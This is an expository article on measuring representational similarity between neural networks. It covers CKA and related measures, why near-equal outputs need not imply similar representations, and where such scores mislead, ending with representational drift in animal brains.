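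None of this guarantees a high CKA score. In the 100-unit example, every unit can be necessary and the two versions match unit by unit, but CKA is 0.20 because one unit has a different scale. Yamins and Nayebi therefore define corrected versions of CKA. One counts each distinct feature once, at a standard scale, and leaves out redundant features. Under their conditions, this version equals 1 when the linear match is exact and approaches 1 as the mismatch shrinks. In transformers, the theorems match individual units and heads in the feed-forward and attention layers, but they guarantee only a linear match for the residual stream.

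Researchers disagree about whether large models are close to minimal. Theiss and colleagues argue that harder tasks need not narrow the set of solutions if networks grow along with the tasks, because the extra units restore the lost freedom. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a model can have far more parameters than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. They infer that added capacity is useful from the steady improvement of language models with size. That is weak evidence about any particular layer, since a larger model could improve overall and still contain duplicated or unused units. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that the share of necessary units must be measured directly, for example by pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

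## How different can representations be when outputs are nearly equal?

In practice, two versions of a model almost never give identical outputs. Even a retrained copy with the same accuracy assigns slightly different probabilities, so the exact cancellations described above are a limiting case. How much a small difference in outputs limits the difference in representations depends on how one measures the outputs. Under the most common measures, a small difference in outputs guarantees very little about how similar the representations are.

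### What the output distribution determines

A quantity inside a model is identifiable if any two models with the same output distribution must have the same value for it. A network's weights are not identifiable, because renumbering the units of a layer changes the weights but not the outputs. The representation in the final hidden layer is much closer to being identifiable.

The results below cover models that choose among $k$ labels, which may be image classes or the possible next tokens of a text. The model turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ of $m$ numbers, the embedding. It also has a vector $g(y)$ of the same length for each label $y$, the unembedding. The inner product of the two is the label's logit, and the softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

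$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)}.$$

In a language model such as GPT-2, $f(x)$ is the final hidden state, which the output matrix multiplies, and $g(y)$ is that matrix's vector for token $y$. The layers that compute $f(x)$ can have any architecture.

The theorems also need a diversity condition, which is that the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings must each span all $m$ dimensions. This requires at least $m+1$ labels. The smallest GPT-2 has enough, with 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, but a ten-class image classifier with 512 units in its final layer does not.

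Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models have the same output distribution, an invertible linear map converts the embeddings of one into those of the other. The proof is short. Dividing the probabilities of two labels cancels the softmax denominator, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(y_A\mid x)}{p(y_B\mid x)}=\big(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\big)^{\top}f(x).$$

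If the two models agree on all probabilities, they agree on the left-hand side, so each pair of labels gives one linear equation that connects $f(x)$ with the other model's $f'(x)$. Under the diversity condition one can choose $m$ pairs whose differences are linearly independent. With these differences as the columns of matrices $L$ and $L'$, the equations become $L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x)$, and therefore

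$$f(x)=A f'(x),\qquad A=L^{-\top}L'^{\top}.$$

The matrix $A$ is the same for every input, because $L$ and $L'$ depend only on the labels.

The output distribution can't determine any more than this, because the unembeddings can cancel any invertible map of the embeddings, as in the earlier case of two layers with no nonlinearity between them. But if fine-tuning leaves the output matrix frozen, then $L=L'$ and $A$ is the identity, so a copy with exactly the same distribution must have exactly the same final embeddings, unit by unit.

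Roeder and colleagues also tested how close trained models come to the theorem's ideal. In a small simulation with two-dimensional embeddings and 18 classes, mean CCA between two randomly initialised networks rose to nearly its maximum during training. In a second experiment, networks learned to match the top and bottom patches of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Linear similarity between the networks increased with more training, more data and more hidden units. The researchers also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were much more linearly related than three earlier layers. This fits the theory but doesn't test the theorem directly, because the four models differ in width and output distribution.

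### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

The theorem assumes equal distributions. It would be natural to expect nearly equal distributions to give nearly linear relations between embeddings, but Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this fails for the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)},$$

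averaged over inputs. However small a divergence one demands, there are two models that achieve it whose embeddings are far from any linear relation.

In a two-dimensional version of the construction, the unembeddings of twelve labels are arrows of equal length $\rho$ that point to the hours on a clock face. The embedding of each input lies close to the arrow of its own label. The second model swaps some of the arrows and moves each cluster of embeddings along with its arrow. Every input keeps the same angle to its own label's arrow, so the most probable label stays the same, but some labels now have different neighbours. An invertible linear map can stretch, turn or flip the clock face, but it can't change which hours are neighbours, so no such map converts one model's embeddings into the other's.

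Lengthening all the arrows multiplies every logit by the same factor, which pushes the probability of the leading label towards 1 in both models but leaves the embeddings unchanged. The models disagree only on the remaining labels, whose combined probability approaches 0. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair and raised $\rho$ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. Mean CCA never rose above 0.001, even though it is the most lenient measure in the earlier table.

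A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee similar representations either. If each training input has a single correct label, two models can both reach a training loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have embeddings that no linear map relates.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The embeddings had only two dimensions, so the classes had to lie around the origin. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one run, and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. The two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of 0.55. This resembles the rearrangement in the proof, but the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, higher than for any of the simulated pairs. The experiment therefore shows that networks with nearly equal loss can have different representations, but not that ordinary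 training produces nearly equal distributions with very different representations.

### A numerical case with three labels

Suppose two versions of a classifier give these probabilities for one picture of a cat:

| Label | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.99989999 | 0.99989999 | 0 |
| dog | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | −9.2 |
| truck | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | +9.2 |

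Both versions assign the same probability to "cat", and their outputs have a KL divergence of 0.0009 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.00007. But version 1 gives "dog" ten thousand times the probability of "truck", and version 2 reverses this ratio. The logits for these two labels each differ by 9.2 between versions, so the squared logit difference is $9.2^2+9.2^2\approx170$.

KL stays small despite this because it multiplies each label's log-ratio by that label's probability, and 9.2 times 0.0001 is only about 0.0009. The equation from the proof has no such weighting, so the log-ratio of "dog" to "truck" fixes one linear combination of the embedding's coordinates regardless of how likely either label is.

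Embeddings can remain linearly related even when the logits differ greatly. If version 2 exchanged "dog" and "truck" in this way for every input, a single linear map would still connect the two sets of embeddings. The clock example has low CCA because the logits change differently for inputs with different labels.

### Distances that do limit the difference

KL fails because it neglects unlikely labels, so a distance that works has to give them weight. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) propose the log-likelihood variance distance. Roughly, it rescales each label's log-probabilities by how much that label's log-odds vary across inputs, then measures how much the gap between the two models varies from input to input. It repeats this with inputs and labels swapped and takes the largest value. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, a measure of dissimilarity that runs from 0 to 1 and is unaffected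 by the permitted linear maps is at most $2m\epsilon$.

The bound applies only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2m)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions but 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The two CIFAR-10 networks had a distance of about 1.55, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. In experiments on synthetic data, the distance and the dissimilarity still rose and fell together outside this range. Both were lower and varied less between random starts in networks with wider hidden layers.

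Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced this with a simpler distance. Adding a constant to all of an input's logits doesn't change the probabilities, so one first centres the logits to sum to zero. If $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ are the two models' lists of centred logits, the logit distance is defined by

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2.$$

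A small logit distance guarantees a high mean CCA between the embeddings:

$$\text{mean CCA}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}.$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of the $m$ directions in which they vary. If the logits varied equally in all $m$ directions, $m\mu_m$ would be their total variance, and a squared logit distance of 5 per cent of that total would guarantee a mean CCA of at least 0.95.

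Variance is spread much less evenly in real representations. Roeder and colleagues note that most of it tends to lie in a few directions. If the weakest direction has a hundredth of the average variance, a squared logit distance of just 1 per cent of the total reduces the guarantee to zero. A more detailed version of the theorem weights each canonical correlation's shortfall from 1 separately, and can still guarantee that the highest correlations are close to 1 when the bound on the mean is zero.

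High CCA for the embeddings doesn't ensure that the unembeddings have changed to match, so Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter dissimilarity, $d_{\text{rep}}$. For each choice of $m+1$ labels, they compute the matrix $A$ from the proof above, use it to predict one model's embeddings from the other's, and average the squared errors. The square root of this average is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and

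$$d_{\text{rep}}\le\sqrt{\frac{2m}{k-1}}\;\frac{d_{\text{logit}}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

The constant $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value among all the matrices $L$ that can be formed from the labels. With 33 labels and 10 dimensions, there are about two billion ways to choose a reference label and ten others, and a single nearly degenerate choice makes the bound very loose.

For a fine-tuned copy with a frozen output matrix, a simpler bound follows from the definition of the logits. Both versions multiply their embeddings by the same matrix $G$ of centred unembeddings, so $\lVert f(x)-f'(x)\rVert$ is at most $\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert$ divided by the smallest singular value of $G$. This limits how far the raw embeddings can move, without first aligning them by a linear map.

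### Can a KL measurement be converted?

Evaluations often report KL rather than logit distance, so it would help if one implied the other. It does when no label is too unlikely. If both models give every label a probability of at least $\tau$ on every input, with $\tau$ below one third, then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

The table gives the factor for three values of $\tau$, and the squared logit distance that is still possible when the KL divergence is 0.0001.

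| Smallest probability $\tau$ | Factor | Squared logit distance still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,500 | 0.85 |
| 0.00002 | 23 million | 2,300 |
| 0.000000001 | 1.7 trillion | 170 million |

The middle row shows the best case for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which a model reaches only by giving every token the same probability on every input. Any useful language model has a much smaller $\tau$. The conversion can therefore be informative for a classifier with a few classes and moderate confidence, but not for a language model.

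Doubling a label's probability from $\tau$ to $2\tau$ changes its log-probability by 0.69, however small $\tau$ is, while the KL divergence shrinks in proportion to $\tau$. Nielsen and colleagues use this case to show that a better proof could improve the factor $1/\tau$ only by logarithmic terms. The same holds for the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### Students that match a teacher's answers

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually by minimising KL. Nielsen and colleagues compared this with minimising the squared logit distance, using five teachers per dataset and five students per teacher. The datasets were a synthetic task with seven labels, the 100-class image set CIFAR-100, and SUB, a set of generated bird images in 33 classes. Each SUB image also has one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour, and the teachers learned to predict both class and attribute.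 The researchers measured how well linear classifiers could predict the attribute from each student's embeddings.

| Dataset | Model | Label accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | teacher | 0.999 | – | – |
| | KL student | 0.999 | 0.58 | – |
| | logit student | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | teacher | 0.54 | – | – |
| | KL student | 0.48 | 0.52 | – |
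| | logit student | 0.49 | 0.76 | – |
| SUB | teacher | 0.91 | – | 0.92 |
| | KL student | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| | logit student | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

On SUB, the KL students named the birds slightly better than their teachers, but the students' embeddings had lost nearly all linearly readable information about attributes. The chance level is 0.03.

These results are strong evidence that models with equal accuracy can have very different final representations. They are weaker evidence about models with equal KL, because on the synthetic data and SUB the logit students ended up closer to the teacher in KL than the students trained on KL did. Matching logits also has a drawback, because if the teacher's ranking of unlikely labels is mostly noise, the student learns that noise.

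The counterexamples prove that representations can differ substantially when outputs are nearly equal, but they don't show how often this happens. Both papers by Nielsen and colleagues cite work in which separately trained networks have nearly linearly related representations, and the 2026 paper suggests that early training may contribute. If so, the similarity comes from how the networks learned, and a small KL divergence alone doesn't establish it.

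### Only the last layer, and only up to a linear map

All these theorems concern the final embeddings and unembeddings. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending them to earlier layers as an open problem in their 2025 paper. Two models with identical outputs and final embeddings can still differ in their middle layers through any of the function-preserving transformations described earlier. A low similarity score at layer 12 of a 24-layer model can therefore occur at any logit distance.

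Most of the bounds also require equal embedding widths and more labels than dimensions. With fewer labels, some directions in the final layer don't affect any probability, so activity along them can change freely. The equalities and averages are over the whole input distribution, so close agreement on a test set limits the embeddings only for inputs like those in the test set.

Finally, under the theorems, two representations are equivalent if any invertible linear map connects them, including maps that lower linear CKA. If the layer in the earlier 100-unit example were a model's last, multiplying one unit's activations by ten and dividing its unembedding entries by ten would keep the logit distance at zero but lower linear CKA to 0.20. Identical outputs therefore do not guarantee a high CKA at the last layer unless the unembedding matrix is also the same in both versions.

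## When does a similarity score mislead?

The low scores in the earlier examples came from changes to a layer's units, such as rescaling or copying them. Linear CKA can also collapse because the representations of one group of inputs moved, and it can stay near 1 while a layer loses information. The score also depends on how many inputs researchers use, which ones they choose and how they turn tokens into rows. A low or high CKA may therefore be due more to how researchers measured similarity than to the model.

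### Moving part of the data

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when many representations shift together. Take a centred representation matrix $X$, leave a subset $S$ of the inputs in place, and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the altered matrix tends to

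$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs that stay in place. The middle fraction divides the squared length of those inputs' mean representation by the average squared length of all representations. It is small when the unmoved inputs lie scattered around the centre of the data. $D$ is the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio:

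$$D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. $D$ is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and equals the number of units if the variance is the same in every direction.

Suppose 10 per cent of the inputs stay in place, the middle fraction is 0.2 and the effective dimension is 25. CKA then tends to $(0.1/0.9)\times0.2\times\sqrt{25}$, or about 0.11.

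When some inputs are shifted far enough, the difference between moved and unmoved inputs outweighs all other variation in the altered matrix. CKA then compares the original similarities with that one distinction, so the direction of the shift doesn't affect the score. If the next layer's weights map that direction to zero, the shift doesn't change the outputs either.

The theorem also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 25 and an outlier whose original representation had average length, CKA approaches about 0.0005 as the outlier moves farther away. But if the outlier moves in a direction in which the other inputs' representations don't vary, it must travel about 45 times the typical length of a representation to bring CKA down to 0.71, and about 90 times to bring it down to 0.24.

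Davari and colleagues tested these predictions on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear classifier to the last hidden layer's representations of 10,000 training images, and it classified about 91 per cent of them correctly. They then moved the representations of one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and moved representations quickly fell to nearly zero, while the same classifier stayed above 90 per cent accuracy on both sets. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA, but over much larger distances.

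In a test on artificial data, researchers drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. No point moved relative to the others in its own cube, but CKA fell below 0.2. Neighbourhood overlap would have stayed high, since most points kept the same neighbours.

### Rewriting a network's CKA map

These shifts were artificial edits to stored activations. To test whether a working network could have such representations, Davari and colleagues retrained a network's weights. They chose a target CKA map, which gives the CKA between every pair of layers in a network, and trained the network to match it. A second term in the loss kept the network's outputs close to the original ones.

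The original network had a test accuracy of 85.9 per cent. A version trained to make all its layers dissimilar had 85.4 per cent, and a version trained to make them all similar had 85.5. Other versions, whose maps of layer similarity formed pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, had accuracies between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. Accuracy fell further, from 88.7 to 85.2 per cent, when the researchers minimised the similarity between all the blocks of a vision transformer.

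In one of the retrained convolutional networks, the researchers found that the representations of a group of images from one class had moved far away from the rest. Gradient descent produced this kind of shift, which the theorem describes, although the training objective didn't specify it. The objective did reward unusual CKA values, however, which ordinary training doesn't.

Davari and colleagues write that they don't intend to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that some of these transformations may not occur in many applications. They advise the most caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, as it often is for downloaded pretrained models. Their experiments show that CKA can change substantially in trained networks while accuracy barely changes, but not how often this happens. They also report only accuracy, so the share of images on which the models disagree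 may be larger than the half-point drop in accuracy.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A useful measure should respond to changes that matter and not to others. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt call these properties sensitivity and specificity, and test CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA (a weighted variant of CCA) for both.

The specificity test used pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seeds. Such models behave much alike, so their corresponding layers should be similar. However, PWCCA gave a greater distance between the two models' layer 7s than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model, so random initialisation affected it more than large differences in depth did. This is probably because CCA gives weight to low-variance directions, where random initialisation leaves the most noise. CKA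 passed the test, since it placed layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 or 10. Procrustes distance distinguished layers that were at least four or five layers apart.

For the sensitivity test, the researchers deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once the measured distance between the damaged and original layers exceeded the distance between two models with different random seeds. Before any deletions, the probe's accuracy was 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for chance.

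| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The layer has 768 dimensions, so about 23 components were left when the damage showed up in the CKA score. Since CKA compares squared variances, the few largest components determine nearly the whole score, so a CKA close to 1 between two versions is weak evidence that they carry the same information.

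Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitive criteria with measured differences in performance. They took the most accurate model in each collection as a reference and checked whether models whose representations differed more from the reference's also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the Spearman correlations for most of the language tasks.

| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
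|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

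Procrustes distance was rarely the best measure, but it was always close to the best on the tasks where any measure worked. It averaged 0.58, slightly ahead of CKA at 0.56 and PWCCA at 0.54. On the last task, no measure did clearly better than chance at most layers.

The third row also complicates the specificity test. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds had accuracies from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on the misleading pairs, and all three measures partly tracked this variation, even though the researchers computed them on ordinary inputs. So some of the measures' sensitivity to random seeds, which had looked like noise, reflected real differences in behaviour.

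### Too few inputs

The standard CKA formula is biased upward with few inputs because of the diagonals of the two tables of inner products, which hold each input's inner product with itself. These entries are all positive, so when the tables are multiplied entry by entry, the diagonal adds a positive amount even if the two versions are unrelated, while the off-diagonal products average out to about zero.

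The size of the error is easy to estimate for random matrices. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* gives an approximation which, for two unrelated matrices with $P$ units and $N$ inputs each, reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1}.$$

Two unrelated layers of 4,096 units would score 0.80 on 1,000 inputs. Real layers vary mainly in a few directions, so the effective dimension roughly replaces the number of units in this calculation. With an effective dimension of 25, unrelated layers would score only about 0.02 on 1,000 inputs, but about 0.45 on 30 inputs.

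For similar versions, the same error makes drift look smaller. If the true CKA is 0.5 and both versions have an effective dimension of 100, the standard formula gives about 0.75 on 100 inputs and 0.55 on 1,000. Someone who measured an early pair of checkpoints on 100 inputs and a later pair on 1,000 could mistake the drop in score for drift.

The debiased estimator sets the diagonals to zero before it does anything else. If $K$ and $L$ are the uncentred tables without their diagonals, $n$ is the number of inputs and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, it computes

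$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(KL)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}KL\mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds the products. The other two terms account for centring without reintroducing the diagonal. Debiased CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$, which can be slightly negative for unrelated representations.

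*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* shows how much bias in standard CKA can distort comparisons between image networks and recordings of human brains. When the researchers shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the response to a different image, standard CKA hardly changed, and with magnetoencephalography recordings it didn't change at all. Debiased CKA correctly fell to about zero. Shuffling the rows of one matrix is an easy check for any comparison of model versions too.

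Corrections can reduce the bias in estimates of CKA and of the squared Procrustes distance, but Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of either can be unbiased. For small samples, they recommend a related distance that compares the two tables by subtraction and has an unbiased estimator. This distance isn't normalised, so a uniform change of scale counts as a difference.

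The usual debiased estimator can also err in the opposite direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that it underestimates similarity when researchers record only some of the units. If two versions have effective dimension $D$ and one samples $Q$ units from each independently, the score shrinks by a factor of about

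$$\frac{1}{1+(D-1)/Q}.$$

With 200 units and an effective dimension of 300, two perfectly aligned representations would score 0.40. Neuroscientists can't avoid this problem because they can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. Chun and colleagues provide an estimator that corrects for it. With an artificial network, one can usually avoid the problem by recording every unit.

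### Irrelevant activity

Noise that no later layer uses can bring CKA close to zero. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to penalise similarity to an earlier network so that a new one would solve the same task differently. They realised that, if the penalty used CKA, the new network could keep the old solution in some of its dimensions and still lower the score by filling the rest with strong, irrelevant activity.

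If the old representations occupy $k$ dimensions, adding enough noise in other dimensions reduces CKA to at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $n$ inputs. With $k=10$ and $n=1{,}000$ that is 0.1, even though the new network contains the old representation intact. A linear regression that predicts the old activations from the new ones still fits perfectly, which shows that the old representation is still there. Regression in the other direction doesn't show this, because the old activations can't predict the noise.

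Noise can also raise a similarity score. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to representations averaged over a language model's tokens raised standard CKA, though not the debiased version. Strong noise in many dimensions pulls standard CKA towards a level that depends on the number of inputs and the effective dimension. Two versions of one model usually start above that level, so noise lowers their score, but it can raise the score of barely related representations, which may start below it.

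### Which inputs?

A similarity score describes a model's representations only for the inputs used to compute it. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) notes that absolute CKA values depend on the evaluation dataset, so it reports only changes in CKA on one fixed dataset.

Some inputs make networks look more alike than they are. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and one left untrained. The early layers of all three had high CKA, although their filters looked very different and their features were not equally useful for linear probes. The researchers used the debiased estimator, so too few inputs can't explain the result. This is plausibly because images with similar pixels get similar representations in almost any early layer. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one on the same inputs shows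 how much similarity comes from the inputs alone.

Symmetric inputs can have the opposite effect. A set of inputs is symmetric if some transformation, such as rotating every image by the same angle, leaves the set unchanged. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) begins with four ReLU units that encode directions on a circle. Each unit responds most strongly to one direction, and these preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle, whatever that angle is, gives an equally good code, because a matching change in the readout still recovers every direction exactly.

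The similarities between inputs nevertheless change. If the units prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, inputs at these four angles have orthogonal representations. When the preferences turn by 45 degrees, the inner product between the representations of neighbouring inputs rises from 0 to 0.5. Linear CKA between the codes before and after the turn is 0.82 on these inputs. CKA is unchanged by rotations of the representations, but this turn is a rotation of the inputs only, so the score falls below 1.

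To see whether learning produces such differences, the researchers trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. Each network learned its own angle, which had no clear relation to its reconstruction error ($r=0.03$). But CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their angles grew ($r=-0.91$).

The effect shrinks when units cover the circle densely. In the simple model, the range over which the similarity can vary falls from 0.5 with four units to about 0.1 with eight. But training can undo this. In one simulation, 15 units gradually aligned into four groups. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that the similarity tables of three pretrained image models vary with rotation. They present this only as proof that the effect can exist in such models, because object recognition may depend on orientation. If upright and upside-down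 images require different answers, the angle matters to the task and the change in CKA is not misleading.

### Tokens and very large activations

A language model produces one representation per token, so researchers have to decide what counts as a row. Recent papers do this in four ways:

- *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) takes the last input token of each problem.
- *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses the tokens of one query as rows and averages the CKA of 100 queries.
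- *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* uses all tokens except padding.
- *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* averages the tokens of each text.

Scores from different methods aren't comparable. A comparison within one query can also mislead, because it has only one row per token, and if the query is short, having so few rows biases the score upward. Averaging the scores of 100 such queries reduces random error but not this bias, since every score is biased in the same direction.

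CKA can also mislead because transformer language models often give a few tokens, such as the first in a text, far larger activations than the rest. If each token is a row of the activation matrix, these tokens are outliers of the kind in Davari and colleagues' theorem, and they can raise or lower CKA.

For example, suppose we compare two versions of a model on 1,000 tokens, including the first tokens of ten texts. Those ten tokens have the same representation, which is ten times as long as a typical one and points in a direction the other tokens don't use. The other tokens have an effective dimension of 25. If both versions have these outliers, CKA is about 0.96 even when the other tokens' representations are unrelated between versions. If only one version has them, CKA is about 0.20 even when the other tokens' representations are unchanged.

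These figures were calculated, not measured on a language model, but there is evidence of the upward error in image networks. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, who found that a few dominant inputs caused the high CKA between the later layers of very large networks.

Leaving out the first token, or dividing each row by its norm, limits the effect of a very large first-token vector on the similarity score. Averaging over tokens doesn't always limit it, because that vector counts for more in the average of a short text than of a long one. The averaged representations may then mostly reflect text length.

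### Errors and checks

In the table, "too low" means the score suggests more change than matters to the function, and "too high" means it hides change. The entries refer to linear CKA unless they name another measure.

| Fault | Direction of error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A group of inputs, or one extreme input, moved in a direction that later layers ignore | too low | plot the lengths of the representations; recompute without the extreme inputs; compare neighbourhood overlap |
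| Both versions share a few very large activations | too high | leave out those tokens or divide each row by its length |
| The change affects only small principal components | too high | compute Procrustes distance; train probes on both versions |
| Random seeds change low-variance directions | too low for CCA-based measures | compare with the difference between two seeds |
| Few inputs relative to the effective dimension | too high | use the debiased estimator; shuffle the rows of one version |
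| Only some units recorded | too low with the usual debiased estimator | save all units or use the estimator by Chun and colleagues |
| Strong irrelevant activity in one version | usually too low; standard CKA can rise if it was low to begin with | predict the old activations from the new ones by linear regression |
| Symmetric inputs | too low | transform the inputs of one version, for example by rotating them, and see whether the score recovers |
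| Inputs that almost any network represents alike | too high | compare with an untrained network |
| Different choice of tokens or dataset | either | keep both fixed; repeat with a second choice |

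## Where has drift with stable performance been observed?

Davari and colleagues deliberately retrained networks to have unusual CKA scores. Drift also occurs unintentionally, in animals recorded over weeks and in networks that learn new tasks or are fine-tuned. The evidence that behaviour stayed stable is uneven. Some researchers retested the same task at every step, some tested a different task, and some assumed that behaviour had not changed.

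### Drift in animal brains

Neuroscientists can now record from the same neurons in awake animals for weeks or months, and they have found drift in many brain areas. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* cites Driscoll and colleagues' *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (2017) and Schoonover and colleagues' *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021) as cases in which neural activity changed over days and weeks while behaviour remained stable.

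Drift is widespread but not universal. The review *Learning continually with representational drift* lists reports from rodents, monkeys, songbirds, zebrafish and humans. Drift is fastest in the hippocampus, which supports recent memories, and in association areas of the cortex. It is slower in regions closer to sensory input or motor output. Bats that fly fixed routes have very stable spatial codes, and face-responsive neurons in monkeys can keep the same response preferences for months. In zebra finches, neurons in a region that controls song can drift during practice but hardly drift during performance.

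The information decoded from a large population of neurons often stays fairly stable even as the responses of single neurons change. A common explanation is that the relations among stimuli persist, as in the model of place responses that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe. If so, representational similarity analysis (RSA) should show little drift.

Recordings from mice only partly support this account. In *Representational drift under spontaneous activity*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) reanalysed activity in the visual cortex of mice that saw the same stimuli on different days. They counted a neuron as active for a stimulus if it fired above the mean rate. In their example mouse, nearly half of the active neurons for a given stimulus changed between sessions, and the average response of the whole population to that stimulus correlated only weakly across sessions.

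For each session, the researchers then made a table of the correlations between the responses to every pair of stimuli, and they correlated the tables from different sessions, which is the original form of RSA. The correlation between tables was about 0.4, far below the maximum of 1, but it was almost the same whether the sessions were close together or far apart. So the relations among stimuli changed between sessions, but the changes didn't build up over time.

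Some of the gap between 0.4 and 1 may come from noise in the neural recordings, which lowers the score of every pair of sessions, even those close together in time. Comparing two halves of the same session would show how much. The tables also contain Pearson correlations across neurons, which can change even if the representations only rotate. To account for this, Yang and colleagues measured the angles between the lines that connect the average responses to different stimuli, because rotation doesn't affect these angles. The angles changed too, again by an amount that hardly depended on the time between sessions.

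This analysis concerns responses to stimuli, not performance on a task, so it does not test whether the mice's perception was stable. Even in experiments that track performance, an animal never behaves in exactly the same way twice. *Learning continually with representational drift* repeats a caution by Micou and O'Leary that the usual definition of drift assumes identical inputs and outputs, which biological experiments rarely achieve. An animal may attend to a different part of the scene or move slightly differently, and this can change neural activity without any lasting change in the brain. The review therefore recommends measuring drift over long periods, using as many recordings as possible.

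### Proposed explanations

One possible cause of drift is that synapses, the connections between neurons, constantly form and disappear, even when the animal is learning nothing. This turnover alone would gradually erase what the animal had learned, so some other process must maintain performance.

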